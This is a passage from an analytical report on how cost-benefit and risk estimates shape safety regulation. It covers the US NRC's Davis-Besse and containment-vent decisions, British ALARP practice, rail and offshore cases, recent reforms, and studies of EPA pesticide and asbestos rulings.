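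With the NRC's method, whether the added risk exceeds the limit also depends on the shutdown date. Waiting from 31 December until the end of March would have added about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is over the limit. Waiting until 16 February, the agreed date, added 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is under it. The limit may have changed the decision by leading staff to refuse the longer delay and accept the shorter one. But the NRC did not say so in its reply, and the agreed date could have kept the risk under the limit by coincidence.

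The NRC and the auditors gave conflicting accounts of how the risk estimate affected the decision. According to the NRC, staff compared the estimate with Regulatory Guide 1.174 and found it acceptable, but experts in other fields gave more weight to the strength remaining in cracked nozzles. The auditors thought the PRA had played an important part in the decision but could not tell how staff had used it. They found no record from the time to support the claim that staff had relied on the 5 × 10⁻⁶ figure. They also reported that staff had at first concluded that several of the guide's safety principles were not met, whereas the NRC said its staff had believed the plant met the regulations.

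The NRC did not explain its decision in writing until December 2002, a year after making it. That document is therefore weak evidence of whether the estimate changed the outcome. Managers may have dropped the shutdown order because of the estimate, or they may have already agreed to the delay on other grounds and used the comparison to justify it afterwards.

Both versions of the estimate left out the most serious danger, which was that boric acid from leaking nozzles could eat through the reactor's steel lid. On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered that the acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

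NRC staff had based their risk estimate on a nozzle breaking off a sound reactor lid. At six similar plants, leaks had left dry crystals that did not corrode the steel, and staff believed that FirstEnergy had cleaned off earlier deposits at Davis-Besse. NRC inspectors there had seen boric acid on the lid but did not recognise what it meant or fully report it. The auditors' consultants judged the estimate too low because it ignored corrosion. Staff had also done no uncertainty analysis, which the consultants thought would have shown a range so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.

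The NRC correctly pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, but that shutdown would also have ended the danger seven weeks sooner. If the number influenced the decision, it made the plant less safe during those weeks.

### Filtered containment vents, 2012 to 2015

The Fukushima accident led to a similar dispute over the cost test. When a core melts, pressure can build up inside the structure around the reactor, called the containment, until the structure fails. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but that releases radioactive material. A filter would trap most of it. Thirty-one American reactors had the same type of containment as Fukushima or a closely related one.

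In November 2012, NRC staff compared two improvements for these reactors. NRC's *Evaluation of Options* estimates that a vent that would still work after a core had melted would cost $2 million per reactor, and that adding a filter would cost $15 million. Staff assumed 2 × 10⁻⁵ relevant accidents per reactor-year. The expected public dose was 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year with the existing plans, 5.9 with the stronger vent and 2.0 with the filter. Compared with the existing plans, the filter would avert 8.2 person-rem a year. At $2,000 per person-rem over 17.6 discounted years, the health benefit is about $290,000.

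| $ million per reactor | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Workers' health | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Property outside the plant | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Property at the plant | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Total benefit | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Total cost | 2.03 | 16.1 |
| Benefit minus cost | −1.25 | −14.8 |

Both improvements failed the test, and the filter's benefits covered only 8 percent of its cost. Staff then tried other inputs, and the first four rows below show their results for the filter. The last three rows combine figures that staff reported separately for a much larger release, in which the plant's water pool and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material. They estimated that this release would cause $33 billion in economic damage, compared with $850 million in one of their standard cases, and that a filter would avert nearly 4 million person-rem.

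| Inputs changed | Benefit minus cost of the filter, $ million per reactor |
|---|---|
| None | −14.8 |
| $4,000 per person-rem | −14.5 |
| Accident frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.7 |
| $4,000 per person-rem and frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.4 |
| $33 billion of damage | −3.8 |
| $33 billion of damage and 4 million person-rem averted | −1.3 |
| $33 billion, 4 million person-rem and $4,000 per person-rem | +1.5 |

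Doubling the dollar value of radiation dose alone adds only $0.3 million, because health is a small part of the total. The frequency of accidents and the size of the release matter far more. With the standard release, the filter would break even at an accident frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, twelve times the best estimate and slightly above the upper value that staff tested. With the large release, it would break even at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, only 9 percent above the best estimate. The result therefore depends mainly on how well a pool and sprays would work during an accident, which staff considered highly uncertain.

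The cost of the filter could also reverse the result. Some people outside the agency expected it to cost $30 million to $45 million, and at $30 million it would fail the cost test in every row.

Staff acknowledged that the quantified benefits alone did not justify either improvement. They still recommended the filter because these containments were likely to fail after a core melted, and a filter would strengthen this last barrier. They also expected a filtered vent to help control hydrogen and make operators more willing to vent. Most other countries with such reactors had installed filters or planned to.

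The commissioners did not follow the recommendation. In March 2013 they required the stronger vent and told staff to develop a rule on ways of filtering releases, which could have led to filters at some plants. They stopped work on that rule in 2015 and never required filters.

The vent and the filter both failed the cost test, but the commissioners required only the vent, so they evidently didn't treat failing the test as decisive. The size of the shortfall may have mattered, since the vent's benefits covered 38 percent of its cost. But the nuclear industry had also argued that plants could limit a release using water and existing equipment, which gave the commissioners another reason not to require the filter.

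### Past decisions against the numbers

While considering the filters, the commissioners wanted to know how often the NRC had done what its staff were proposing. On 29 January 2013, they asked staff to list earlier backfit analyses that had relied on qualitative factors, and to identify those in which such factors had justified a change whose quantified benefits alone might not have outweighed its cost (Vietti-Cook, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

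In August 2014, staff attached to Satorius's paper a list of 15 actions for which "qualitative factors justified a decision" that the numbers might not have supported. The list is weak evidence that the NRC often overrode its own calculations, because in 11 of the 15 cases staff had quantified the costs but none of the benefits, so the total was bound to be negative. This group includes the two most expensive rules. One, on security at power reactors, cost between $590 million and $857 million, and the other, on drug testing and other checks of workers' fitness for duty, cost between $445 million and $694 million.

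Staff had quantified benefits in the other four cases:

- the 2013 order for stronger vents
- a 2007 rule on licensing procedures
- a 2004 letter about debris that could block emergency cooling, where the result was positive in some scenarios and negative in others
- a proposed 2006 letter about electrical faults after fires, which the commissioners refused to issue

Only four of the 15 actions had to pass the backfit cost test in whole or in part, not counting a guide that repeats the security rule's figures. These were the vent order and the rules on security, fitness for duty and emergency preparedness. Of the four, only the vent order had quantified benefits, and it came after the commissioners' request. The list therefore contains no case from before the request in which staff had estimated both costs and benefits, found that a backfit failed the cost test, and imposed it anyway.

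One explanation is that the cost test is hard to override once staff have completed it. Another is that staff leave benefits unquantified when they expect a measure to fail. A third possibility is that they are avoiding the effort of quantifying. This came up in August 2014 at a closed meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who review the NRC's technical work. John Stetkar asked whether qualitative factors are "a surrogate for laziness" (transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee*, 2014). He thought staff could often estimate an uncertain benefit and show decision-makers the range. Fred Schofer, of the NRC staff, called the phrase "unusually harsh" and replied that some benefits are too uncertain to quantify with the data and time available.

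William Shack, a consultant to the committee, criticised the filter analysis because staff had shown how likely different accident frequencies were, but had said only that the consequences could be ten times greater. They had also mostly varied one input at a time. This matters because no single change in the table makes the filter worthwhile, but some combinations do. Joy Rempe, a committee member, thought the calculation left out major costs. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its other reactors and had to pay for replacement energy. Schofer said that staff had considered a shutdown of similar American reactors, but not of the whole fleet.

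Satorius proposed new guidance with methods for weighing qualitative factors, which might include giving each factor a weight. Shack objected that he could choose weights to produce whatever answer someone wanted. In his paper, Satorius acknowledges a related disadvantage, that a formal process may make a subjective judgement seem objective. Under later NRC guidance, staff should instead quantify more. When they cannot fully quantify a requirement's effect, they should still estimate its bounds as far as is practical.

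### Moving spent fuel to dry casks

The NRC faced a similar choice about spent fuel, which American plants keep in pools of water near the reactor. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Owners eventually move older fuel into dry casks, and moving it sooner would leave less in the pool to burn. In 2013 NRC staff concluded that the safety benefit did not justify requiring owners to move fuel sooner, and the commissioners accepted that conclusion in 2014.

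Staff could not apply the usual limits on core damage frequency because a spent fuel pool contains no reactor core. At the advisory committee's meeting, Stetkar suggested that this limitation came from the tools staff had available. A PRA that extended to health effects could cover a release from a pool as well as one from a reactor. Schofer answered that where the usual limits do not fit, staff go back to the NRC's underlying qualitative safety goal, and had done so here.

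Critics disputed the calculation. In a letter to the agency, NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, pointed out that some of the NRC's own technical staff had dissented from the conclusion and seriously criticised how the analysis compared costs and benefits. NIRS also accused the staff of relying on discredited studies to answer an outside expert's objections. Shack objected that staff had calculated an upper bound for the damage, which he called "colossal", and then set it aside as too unlikely without showing how likely it was.

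Critics can accept the NRC's method and still reach the opposite result by using other inputs. If an analyst doubles the value of each person-rem, doubles the population dose by including people beyond the vent analysis's 50-mile cut-off, and triples the frequency of a fire, the health benefit becomes twelve times as large. A measure whose benefits had covered a tenth of its cost would then pass, if the property benefits rose by the same factor. The new result would be no more certain than the original, but each change might be defensible on its own, so a single estimate without a range did not settle the argument.

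### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Many of the resulting changes are still proposals. They would let owners replace additional fixed requirements with risk estimates. The agency has also become less willing to keep rules whose benefits nobody has quantified.

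The main licensing proposal, published on 1 July 2026, contains 17 measures, including what Power Magazine describes as "risk-informed alternatives" to long-standing prescriptive requirements. American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that the NRC would still prefer sites with few people nearby, but would accept more populated ones if an assessment compared the risks and benefits to society. The current siting criteria are more prescriptive. Under the proposal, an estimate of accident risk could help determine where a company may build a reactor.

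A second proposal would remove a cost comparison. Owners must currently keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the doses are already below the legal limits. This principle is much like the British ALARP duty. The NRC wants to rely on the limits alone. Its reason, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, is that keeping ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit".

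The order could also change the result of the backfit formula. As the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, it directs the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very low doses. The formula depends on this assumption when it counts a million tiny doses the same as a thousand larger ones. In the vent analysis, staff assumed that people would return home once their expected dose fell below a set level, such as half a rem a year, so part of the population dose came from small exposures over many years. If the NRC stopped counting these exposures, the calculated benefit of a vent, a filter or a dry cask would fall, even with no change at the plant.

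Rules with unquantified benefits have become easier to remove. A 2009 rule requires designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cooled, or the containment intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. Under a separate order, 14270, the NRC proposed to let this rule expire. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the agency had not quantified the rule's benefits when it made the rule, and now considered that they did not justify the cost. The aircraft rule is one of the 15 actions on the 2014 list, and the NRC could also cite missing benefit estimates as a reason to drop most of the others.

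The agency is also reducing outside review. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to focus on novel designs and issues significant to safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would direct the committee's expertise to where it matters most. But staff would have to judge which issues are significant, sometimes using a risk estimate. At Davis-Besse, such an estimate would have given the committee no reason to look for corrosion.

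## How ALARP decisions use numbers

Under the ALARP duty, a British company may refuse a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is a stricter cost test than the NRC applies to a backfit. But the law does not specify how to measure the cost or the benefit, and nuclear operators usually make their case without a full calculation.

### The legal test and the tolerability limits

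The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway in a coal mine gave way and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the Board, which argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before an accident happens, an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer is excused from preventing the risk only by showing that the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to it. Asquith called this weighing a "computation", but the judges did not calculate anything themselves.

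The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, gave figures for applying the ALARP test in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. It calls a yearly risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable", and its inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. Risks between these levels are "tolerable" if the company has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE also suggested that the yearly chance of an accident that could kill 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000.

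The upper limits on risk rarely determine the outcome of a case, because most industries operate well below them. Most decisions fall in the middle band, where a company first checks its precautions against good practice and then considers whether anything more is worth doing, which is the only step that needs a cost test.

### How the factor can reverse the answer

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill four workers and has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year. A £200,000 blast wall would halve the expected deaths from 0.002 to 0.001 a year, preventing 0.03 deaths over 30 years. At £2 million for each death prevented, close to the value the British government uses, the benefit is £60,000 before discounting.

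The wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the company must multiply the benefit by a factor that represents gross disproportion before comparing the result with the cost.

| Factor | Most the company would have to spend | Must it build the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60,000 | No |
| 3 | £180,000 | No |
| 10 | £600,000 | Yes |

The company has to build the wall only if the disproportion factor is above 3.3, and no statute specifies whether it should be. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for members of the public at high risk. With those factors, the company would not have to build the wall to protect its four workers, but would have to build it to protect four neighbours at high risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton,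 2025) describes a sliding scale in the nuclear industry, from 10 at the top of the tolerable band to 1 at the bottom.

The accident estimate matters just as much. If the explosion were twice as likely, the wall would pass at a factor of 1.7. Independent teams have produced estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, so an analyst could often get either answer without making an obvious mistake.

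### Where good practice settles the matter first

For a familiar hazard, such as an unguarded machine, a company does not need to estimate the probability of an accident. HSE and the industry already accept some precautions as good practice, and a company that adopts them has usually done enough. HSE generally will not let a company use a cost calculation to justify doing less. Risk estimates can influence the decision more when a technology is new, when a major hazard might need more than the usual precautions, or when engineers must choose between several acceptable designs.

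There is little evidence on how often each happens. Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, reports that a "large majority" of ALARP assessments by nuclear operators rest on qualitative arguments, but gives no count. Operators widely use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how far a measure would reduce risk, but rarely compare that reduction with the measure's cost. An estimate of the risk reduction alone can help an engineer choose a measure, but can't show that the measure is too expensive.

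Inspectors can also make expensive demands when they take good practice from the wrong plant. Hitachi-GE wanted to build a reactor in Britain with its spent fuel pool on an upper floor, as is standard for that type. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected, citing a rule that loads at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design, may be lifted no higher than 30 centimetres. The alternatives included a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. Fingleton judges the alternatives grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk, but the taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check this account.

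Standards can also rise with no change in the estimated risk. When a new plant includes an extra precaution, inspectors and designers may treat it as good practice for the next one. ONR's numerical targets have changed in a similar way. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered several dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of how harmful radiation is had barely changed. Designers then had lower targets to meet.

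### Train protection on British railways

The best-known safety measure stopped by the cost test is automatic train protection (ATP), which continuously checks a train's speed against what the signals allow and brakes if the driver does not. In December 1988 a signalling fault caused a crash at Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. ATP would not have prevented the crash, but Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, recommended fitting it across the network, and British Rail agreed. The commitment did not yet depend on a cost per life.

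British Rail then tried ATP on two routes and estimated in 1994 that the whole programme would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, several times any value then in use for preventing a death. The government accepted in 1995 that fitting ATP everywhere was not worth the money. This passes the counterfactual test about as well as any historical case can, because British Rail had promised the system and an inquiry had recommended it, and the government abandoned the plan after seeing the estimate.

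The choice of factor could have reversed this decision too. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a cost of £14 million is seven times the benefit. That would be grossly disproportionate at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 10.

After the plan fell through, railway engineers developed a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It stops a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but only at signals where the equipment is fitted, and it is less effective at high speed. The £14 million estimate does not apply to TPWS, because both the cost and the number of deaths prevented were lower. A hypothetical system that prevented 70 percent of the deaths for a third of the money would cost about £6.7 million for each death prevented. That is still more than three times £2 million, so a cheaper system would not necessarily pass an ordinary cost-benefit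 test.

In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a goods train, killing seven people. The high-speed train's ATP equipment, fitted for the trial, was switched off. In August 1999 the government made regulations requiring TPWS by the end of 2003. On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. Thames Trains had earlier considered fitting ATP to its trains and had been advised against it in a cost-benefit analysis.

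The regulations requiring TPWS came before the Ladbroke Grove crash, although people often describe them as a response to both Southall and Ladbroke Grove. Southall had made the problem urgent, and engineers already had a cheaper system to offer. Under the regulations, a train company could no longer legally avoid fitting protection by arguing that the cost was disproportionate.

A cost estimate stopped full automatic train protection (ATP) in 1995, but the Ladbroke Grove disaster four years later revived the recommendation to install it. In 2001, John Uff and Lord Cullen, who led a joint inquiry into train protection, recognised that ATP's cost far exceeded what the usual value of preventing a death would justify. They recommended it for faster lines anyway, partly because the public expected it. The railway did not meet the timetable they proposed.

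### Offshore limits and the search for improvements

Offshore operators came to rely on risk calculations after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. British operators must now write a safety case, an argument that they have controlled the major hazards. In Norway, operators also set "risk acceptance criteria", upper limits on risk that a design has to stay within.

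*On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) argues that numerical risk limits encourage engineers to meet the number rather than look for improvements. Suppose the limit is 10 deaths per 100 million working hours and analysts estimate 9 for a new platform. Moving the living quarters further from the gas equipment might lower this to 6 at little cost, but the design already passes, so nobody has to consider the move. If the first estimate were 11, the operator might change an assumption in the analysis to meet the limit before considering changes to the platform. Aven and Vinnem propose dropping the limits, comparing alternative designs and requiring operators to justify rejecting improvements.

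Upper limits have one advantage over a cost test, which adds up expected deaths without regard to who bears the risk. Five divers who each face a 1 in 100 annual chance of death account for 0.05 expected deaths a year, the same as 50,000 people who each face a one in a million chance. Protecting the divers might fail the cost test, but a limit on individual risk would still forbid the work. British regulators use both for this reason, and a company that meets the limit must still look for further reductions. Aven and Vinnem's objection is strongest where operators stop looking once they meet the limit.

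In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) makes the more basic complaint that risk models produced no new insights. He describes giving them up after ten years and arguing for each safety measure in words instead. He says this saved money and revealed more ways to reduce risk, but the only evidence is his own account of his projects.

His criticism of the data is more persuasive. Analysts estimate leaks by counting equipment such as pumps and flanges (bolted pipe joints) and multiplying by past leak rates. Most recorded leaks are small and caused by wear, but large leaks tend to have other causes. In almost half of major leaks, the equipment recorded as the source had not failed. On Piper Alpha, gas escaped from a loosely fitted cover where workers had removed a valve for maintenance. The database would attribute this leak to the flange, although the flange had not failed.

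Miller reports that companies have welded pipes together to reduce the number of flanges in their models, which lowers the calculated risk. But flanges let workers isolate equipment and take it apart for inspection, so calculating the risk may have led these companies to make their plants less safe.

An explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. According to *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, a paper from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, analysts there relied on historical data that did not reflect conditions at the refinery, and underestimated human and organisational failures.

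Defenders of the models can point to Apostolakis's cases, such as the explosive vapour in the Tooele incinerator's airlock, where analysts did find something new. They can also answer one of Miller's statistical arguments. He says that comparing two options is no more reliable than estimating total risk, because if both estimates are ten times too high, the difference between them is too. That is a serious problem for a cost test, which compares the difference with a sum of money. But the error does not change which option ranks higher, so an engineer with a fixed budget would make the same choice. Miller's argument is stronger when the two estimates have separate errors, which can reverse the ranking.

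A safety case can also become too long to help the people it should protect. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and few workers ever read one, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*. Anything an analyst learns from the model does little good if the crew never hears about it.

### Using the cost test to remove protection

Companies sometimes use the cost test to argue that they should be allowed to remove an existing precaution because it costs too much to keep. Safety specialists call this "reverse ALARP".

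In the chemical plant example, suppose £160,000 of the wall's cost is for construction and £40,000 is for 30 years of maintenance. Before construction, the total cost of £200,000 is more than three times the £60,000 benefit. Once the wall is built, the £160,000 cannot be recovered, and keeping the wall costs £40,000 for the same benefit. A company could therefore be right not to build the wall, but wrong to remove it if it had already been built.

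If maintenance cost £100,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour removing the wall, because the company would save £100,000 and lose £60,000 of protection. With a factor of 3, the company would have to keep the wall unless maintenance cost more than £180,000. HSE has resisted even that argument, especially where removal would take a plant below good practice. By contrast, the NRC's limit on added risk openly allows an owner to give up some protection if the calculated increase in risk is small.

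HSE's position protects workers against optimistic calculations, but it can also preserve precautions that do very little. The choice is hardest when equipment wears out. If the wall needs rebuilding after 30 years, the company would have to spend the full £200,000 again. The company can frame the decision as whether to buy a new wall, while an inspector can frame it as whether to remove an old one. The costs and risks are the same either way, but good practice may now include a wall because the plant has had one for so long.

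### What the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found

The taskforce published its final report in November 2025, after the government asked how Britain could build reactors faster and more cheaply. Fingleton supports the ALARP principle but argues that companies and inspectors apply it too cautiously. He describes operators who add precautions because they expect this to be easier than arguing with the regulator. They often can't make a quantitative case against a demand they think is excessive.

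For example, fine air filters added to the same Hitachi-GE design reduced the dose from emissions by about a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, the reduction was 0.0001 mSv a year for the most exposed person. Under the standard assumption that each millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, the filters would lower that person's risk by one in 200 million a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, this is worth a penny a year. Even if a million people each received the same reduction, the benefit would be £10,000 a year.

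A calculation like this is much more reliable than an estimate of how often a platform will explode. Engineers can measure routine emissions, and regulators have agreed how to convert a dose into a risk, although the conversion is uncertain at very low doses. Miller's objections apply mainly to rare accidents, whereas many of Fingleton's complaints concern small, routine doses. A reader can therefore accept both Miller's case for using fewer numbers and Fingleton's case for using more.

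The taskforce also criticised numerical targets. For each of nine kinds of risk, ONR has an upper limit, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower Basic Safety Objective, below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For a member of the public during normal operation, the objective was 0.02 mSv a year. ONR derived it by dividing HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million by the 5 percent risk of death per sievert (1,000 mSv). The objective was less than a hundredth of the average dose in Britain, about 2.7 mSv a year, which comes mostly from natural radiation and medical procedures.

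ONR said the objectives were guidance for inspectors, but Fingleton found that both operators and inspectors treated them as targets, as the word "objective" suggests. Aven and Vinnem's complaint about offshore engineers was nearly the opposite, that they could stop too early because they had met an upper limit. Nuclear engineers kept working to reduce risk because they had not yet reached a much lower figure.

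Fingleton made three main recommendations on these points:

- The government, and not the regulator, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable. Risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should count as ALARP unless there are strong reasons to the contrary.
- Regulators should review their numerical targets and stop companies from treating good practice as a list of requirements.
- New legislation should replace "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate, taking account of the hazard, the cost and whether a measure would prevent a desirable activity.

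The first would make a number count for much more in the decision, because a company below the level would normally have nothing more to prove. The third could have the largest effect on the cost test. If "proportionate" meant a factor close to 1, the company in the example could refuse to build a wall that cost more than £60,000.

The legal position is already uncertain. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) points out that changing the test would affect companies well beyond the nuclear industry, because the same duty covers other employers.

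### What the government and ONR have changed

The government accepted all the recommendations in principle, but its detailed response in March 2026, *Building our nuclear nation*, was more cautious on gross disproportion. The taskforce wanted to replace the term, whereas ministers intend to define it in legislation and planned to finish by the end of 2026. The response also describes the existing test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

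Ministers asked an expert panel to define tolerable and broadly acceptable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026. They said they would keep the legal dose limits, HSE's framework and the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the definitions were more than 90 days late. A think tank, the Centre for British Progress, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

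In a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed raising several of its numerical targets and objectives without waiting for the panel. It also renamed the targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels".

| Yearly dose in normal operation | Old objective | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on site who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Member of the public off site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

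ONR says inspectors should not ask for improvements once a plant meets these levels. It also says the levels are not targets for companies, but it said much the same about the old objectives. It would be better evidence of change if a designer left out a filter that an earlier designer would have included.

The new public level does not match the risk ONR used to derive the old one. On the assumption that ministers have kept, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of about 5 in a million, five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. ONR justifies the new level by the doses likely around nuclear sites and by how accurately people can measure them. These reasons may be sensible, but they do not explain why a risk of 5 in a million is acceptable. The expert panel could explain this, and ONR intends to update its framework when it has the panel's findings.

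In a policy published in September, ONR emphasises that the concept of good practice comes from regulators and that no law prescribes it. Inspectors may draw on standards from other industries. Companies therefore have more room to argue for an alternative, although they will still need evidence that it is safe enough. ONR's draft revised guidance, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), would let a company depart from the recommended approach if it can show equivalent safety.

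Outside commentators disagree about how much will change. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), published in August, 39 Essex Chambers judged that ONR had not yet made a "radical reset" of licensing, but expected regulators eventually to accept some risks that would now stop an application. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms are based on assumption and understate safety risks. In November, industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply to a letter that had criticised excessive risk aversion. They too called for urgent reform, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call for sector-wide culture reset* (2026). ONR plans to publish its final principles by the end of 2026.

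## Whether cost-benefit numbers predict what regulators decide

British nuclear operators rarely compare a measure's cost with the risk it would remove, so there are few ALARP calculations to compare with their decisions. US executive agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981, and some weighed costs against lives before that. Researchers therefore have enough US cases to test statistically whether the estimates predict agencies' decisions.

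Researchers usually study this with a regression. They list every decision of one kind, such as whether to ban each use of a pesticide, and record how many deaths the agency expected each ban to prevent, how much it expected the ban to cost, and political facts such as who lobbied. The regression estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a ban when the others stay the same. If officials weighed costs against lives, they should have been more likely to ban a use when they expected the ban to prevent more deaths, and less likely when they expected it to cost more.

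The results also imply a dollar value for preventing a death. If preventing one more death raises the chance of a ban by as much as an extra $50 million in costs lowers it, the agency is acting as though preventing a death were worth $50 million, even if no official chose that figure.

But estimates can predict decisions without influencing them. The more valuable a pesticide is to farmers, the more they lose from a ban and the harder they will lobby against it. If officials yield to lobbying, valuable pesticides will stay on the market whether or not anyone reads the cost estimates. Similarly, alarm about a chemical could lead scientists to estimate a high risk and officials to ban it. Researchers can include lobbying in the regression only if someone recorded it.

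### Pesticides

In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) studied 19 pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed these pesticides between 1975 and 1989 under a law that required it to weigh their risks against their benefits. It could ban a pesticide on one crop and allow it on another. The 19 pesticides had 245 uses on food crops, and the EPA banned 96 of those uses.

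The EPA's decisions to ban pesticide uses tracked both the cost to growers and the cancer risk to the workers who apply the pesticide. Each additional $1 million that growers would lose in the first year lowered the chance of a ban by about one percentage point, and a higher cancer risk raised it. Politics also mattered, since the EPA was more likely to ban a use when environmental groups had commented on its proposal, and less likely when growers or academics had.

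The apparent effect of costs did not shrink when the researchers took account of the comments, which suggests that lobbying does not explain it. The implied value of preventing a cancer among applicators also stayed between $32 million and $39 million, though with wide margins of error. However, the researchers knew only whether at least one member of each group had commented, and they could not measure the influence of pesticide manufacturers, who commented on nearly every decision.

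The EPA's decisions implied a value of only $60,000 for preventing a cancer among consumers, almost 600 times less than for pesticide applicators. One reason may be that each applicator faces a much larger risk. Another is that officials may not have believed the estimates for consumers. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) gives the example of benomyl, a fungicide. Assuming that nuts carried as much residue as the law allowed, the EPA estimated that benomyl caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts and another 200 through almonds. Most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts, and the EPA banned none of benomyl's 26 uses.

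The EPA was also less likely to ban a pesticide when it had no estimate of the risk to consumers. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that the agency bore the burden of proving that a risk existed.

The sample is less informative than its 245 decisions suggest, because the EPA treated 14 of the 19 pesticides the same way on every crop. Captan, another fungicide, is more informative because its treatment varied by crop. The EPA proposed to ban it on all 65 of its crops but finally banned it on 44, and had estimated negligible benefits for each of those 44. General alarm about the chemical cannot explain why the agency did not ban it on the other 21.

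The final bans also differed from the proposals for six other pesticides. In all, the EPA changed its position on at least 70 of the 245 uses. It could have done so because of new estimates, lobbying, or both.

A University of Maryland thesis supervised by Cropper, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, examined 2,722 later decisions on older pesticides. It found that estimated risks to consumers did influence the steps the EPA took to reduce people's exposure. The 1992 study could not have detected this because it counted restricted uses as allowed.

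### Asbestos and toxic air pollutants

Van Houtven and Cropper applied the same method to two other groups of EPA decisions. In 1985 the agency announced that it intended to ban asbestos in 39 products, and later estimated the costs and the cancers prevented for 31 of them. The estimated cost per cancer prevented was about $100,000 for one type of brake lining and more than $10 billion for the diaphragms used in some industrial equipment.

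The EPA banned 21 of the 31 products. The regression implied that the agency valued preventing a cancer at $49 million. Banning every product for which a ban would cost less than this per cancer prevented would match 27 of the 31 decisions, compared with 21 for banning everything. The $49 million was about ten times the extra pay that workers in risky jobs appeared to require for each expected death. A federal appeals court later overturned the ban, partly because it judged the costs too high for the benefits.

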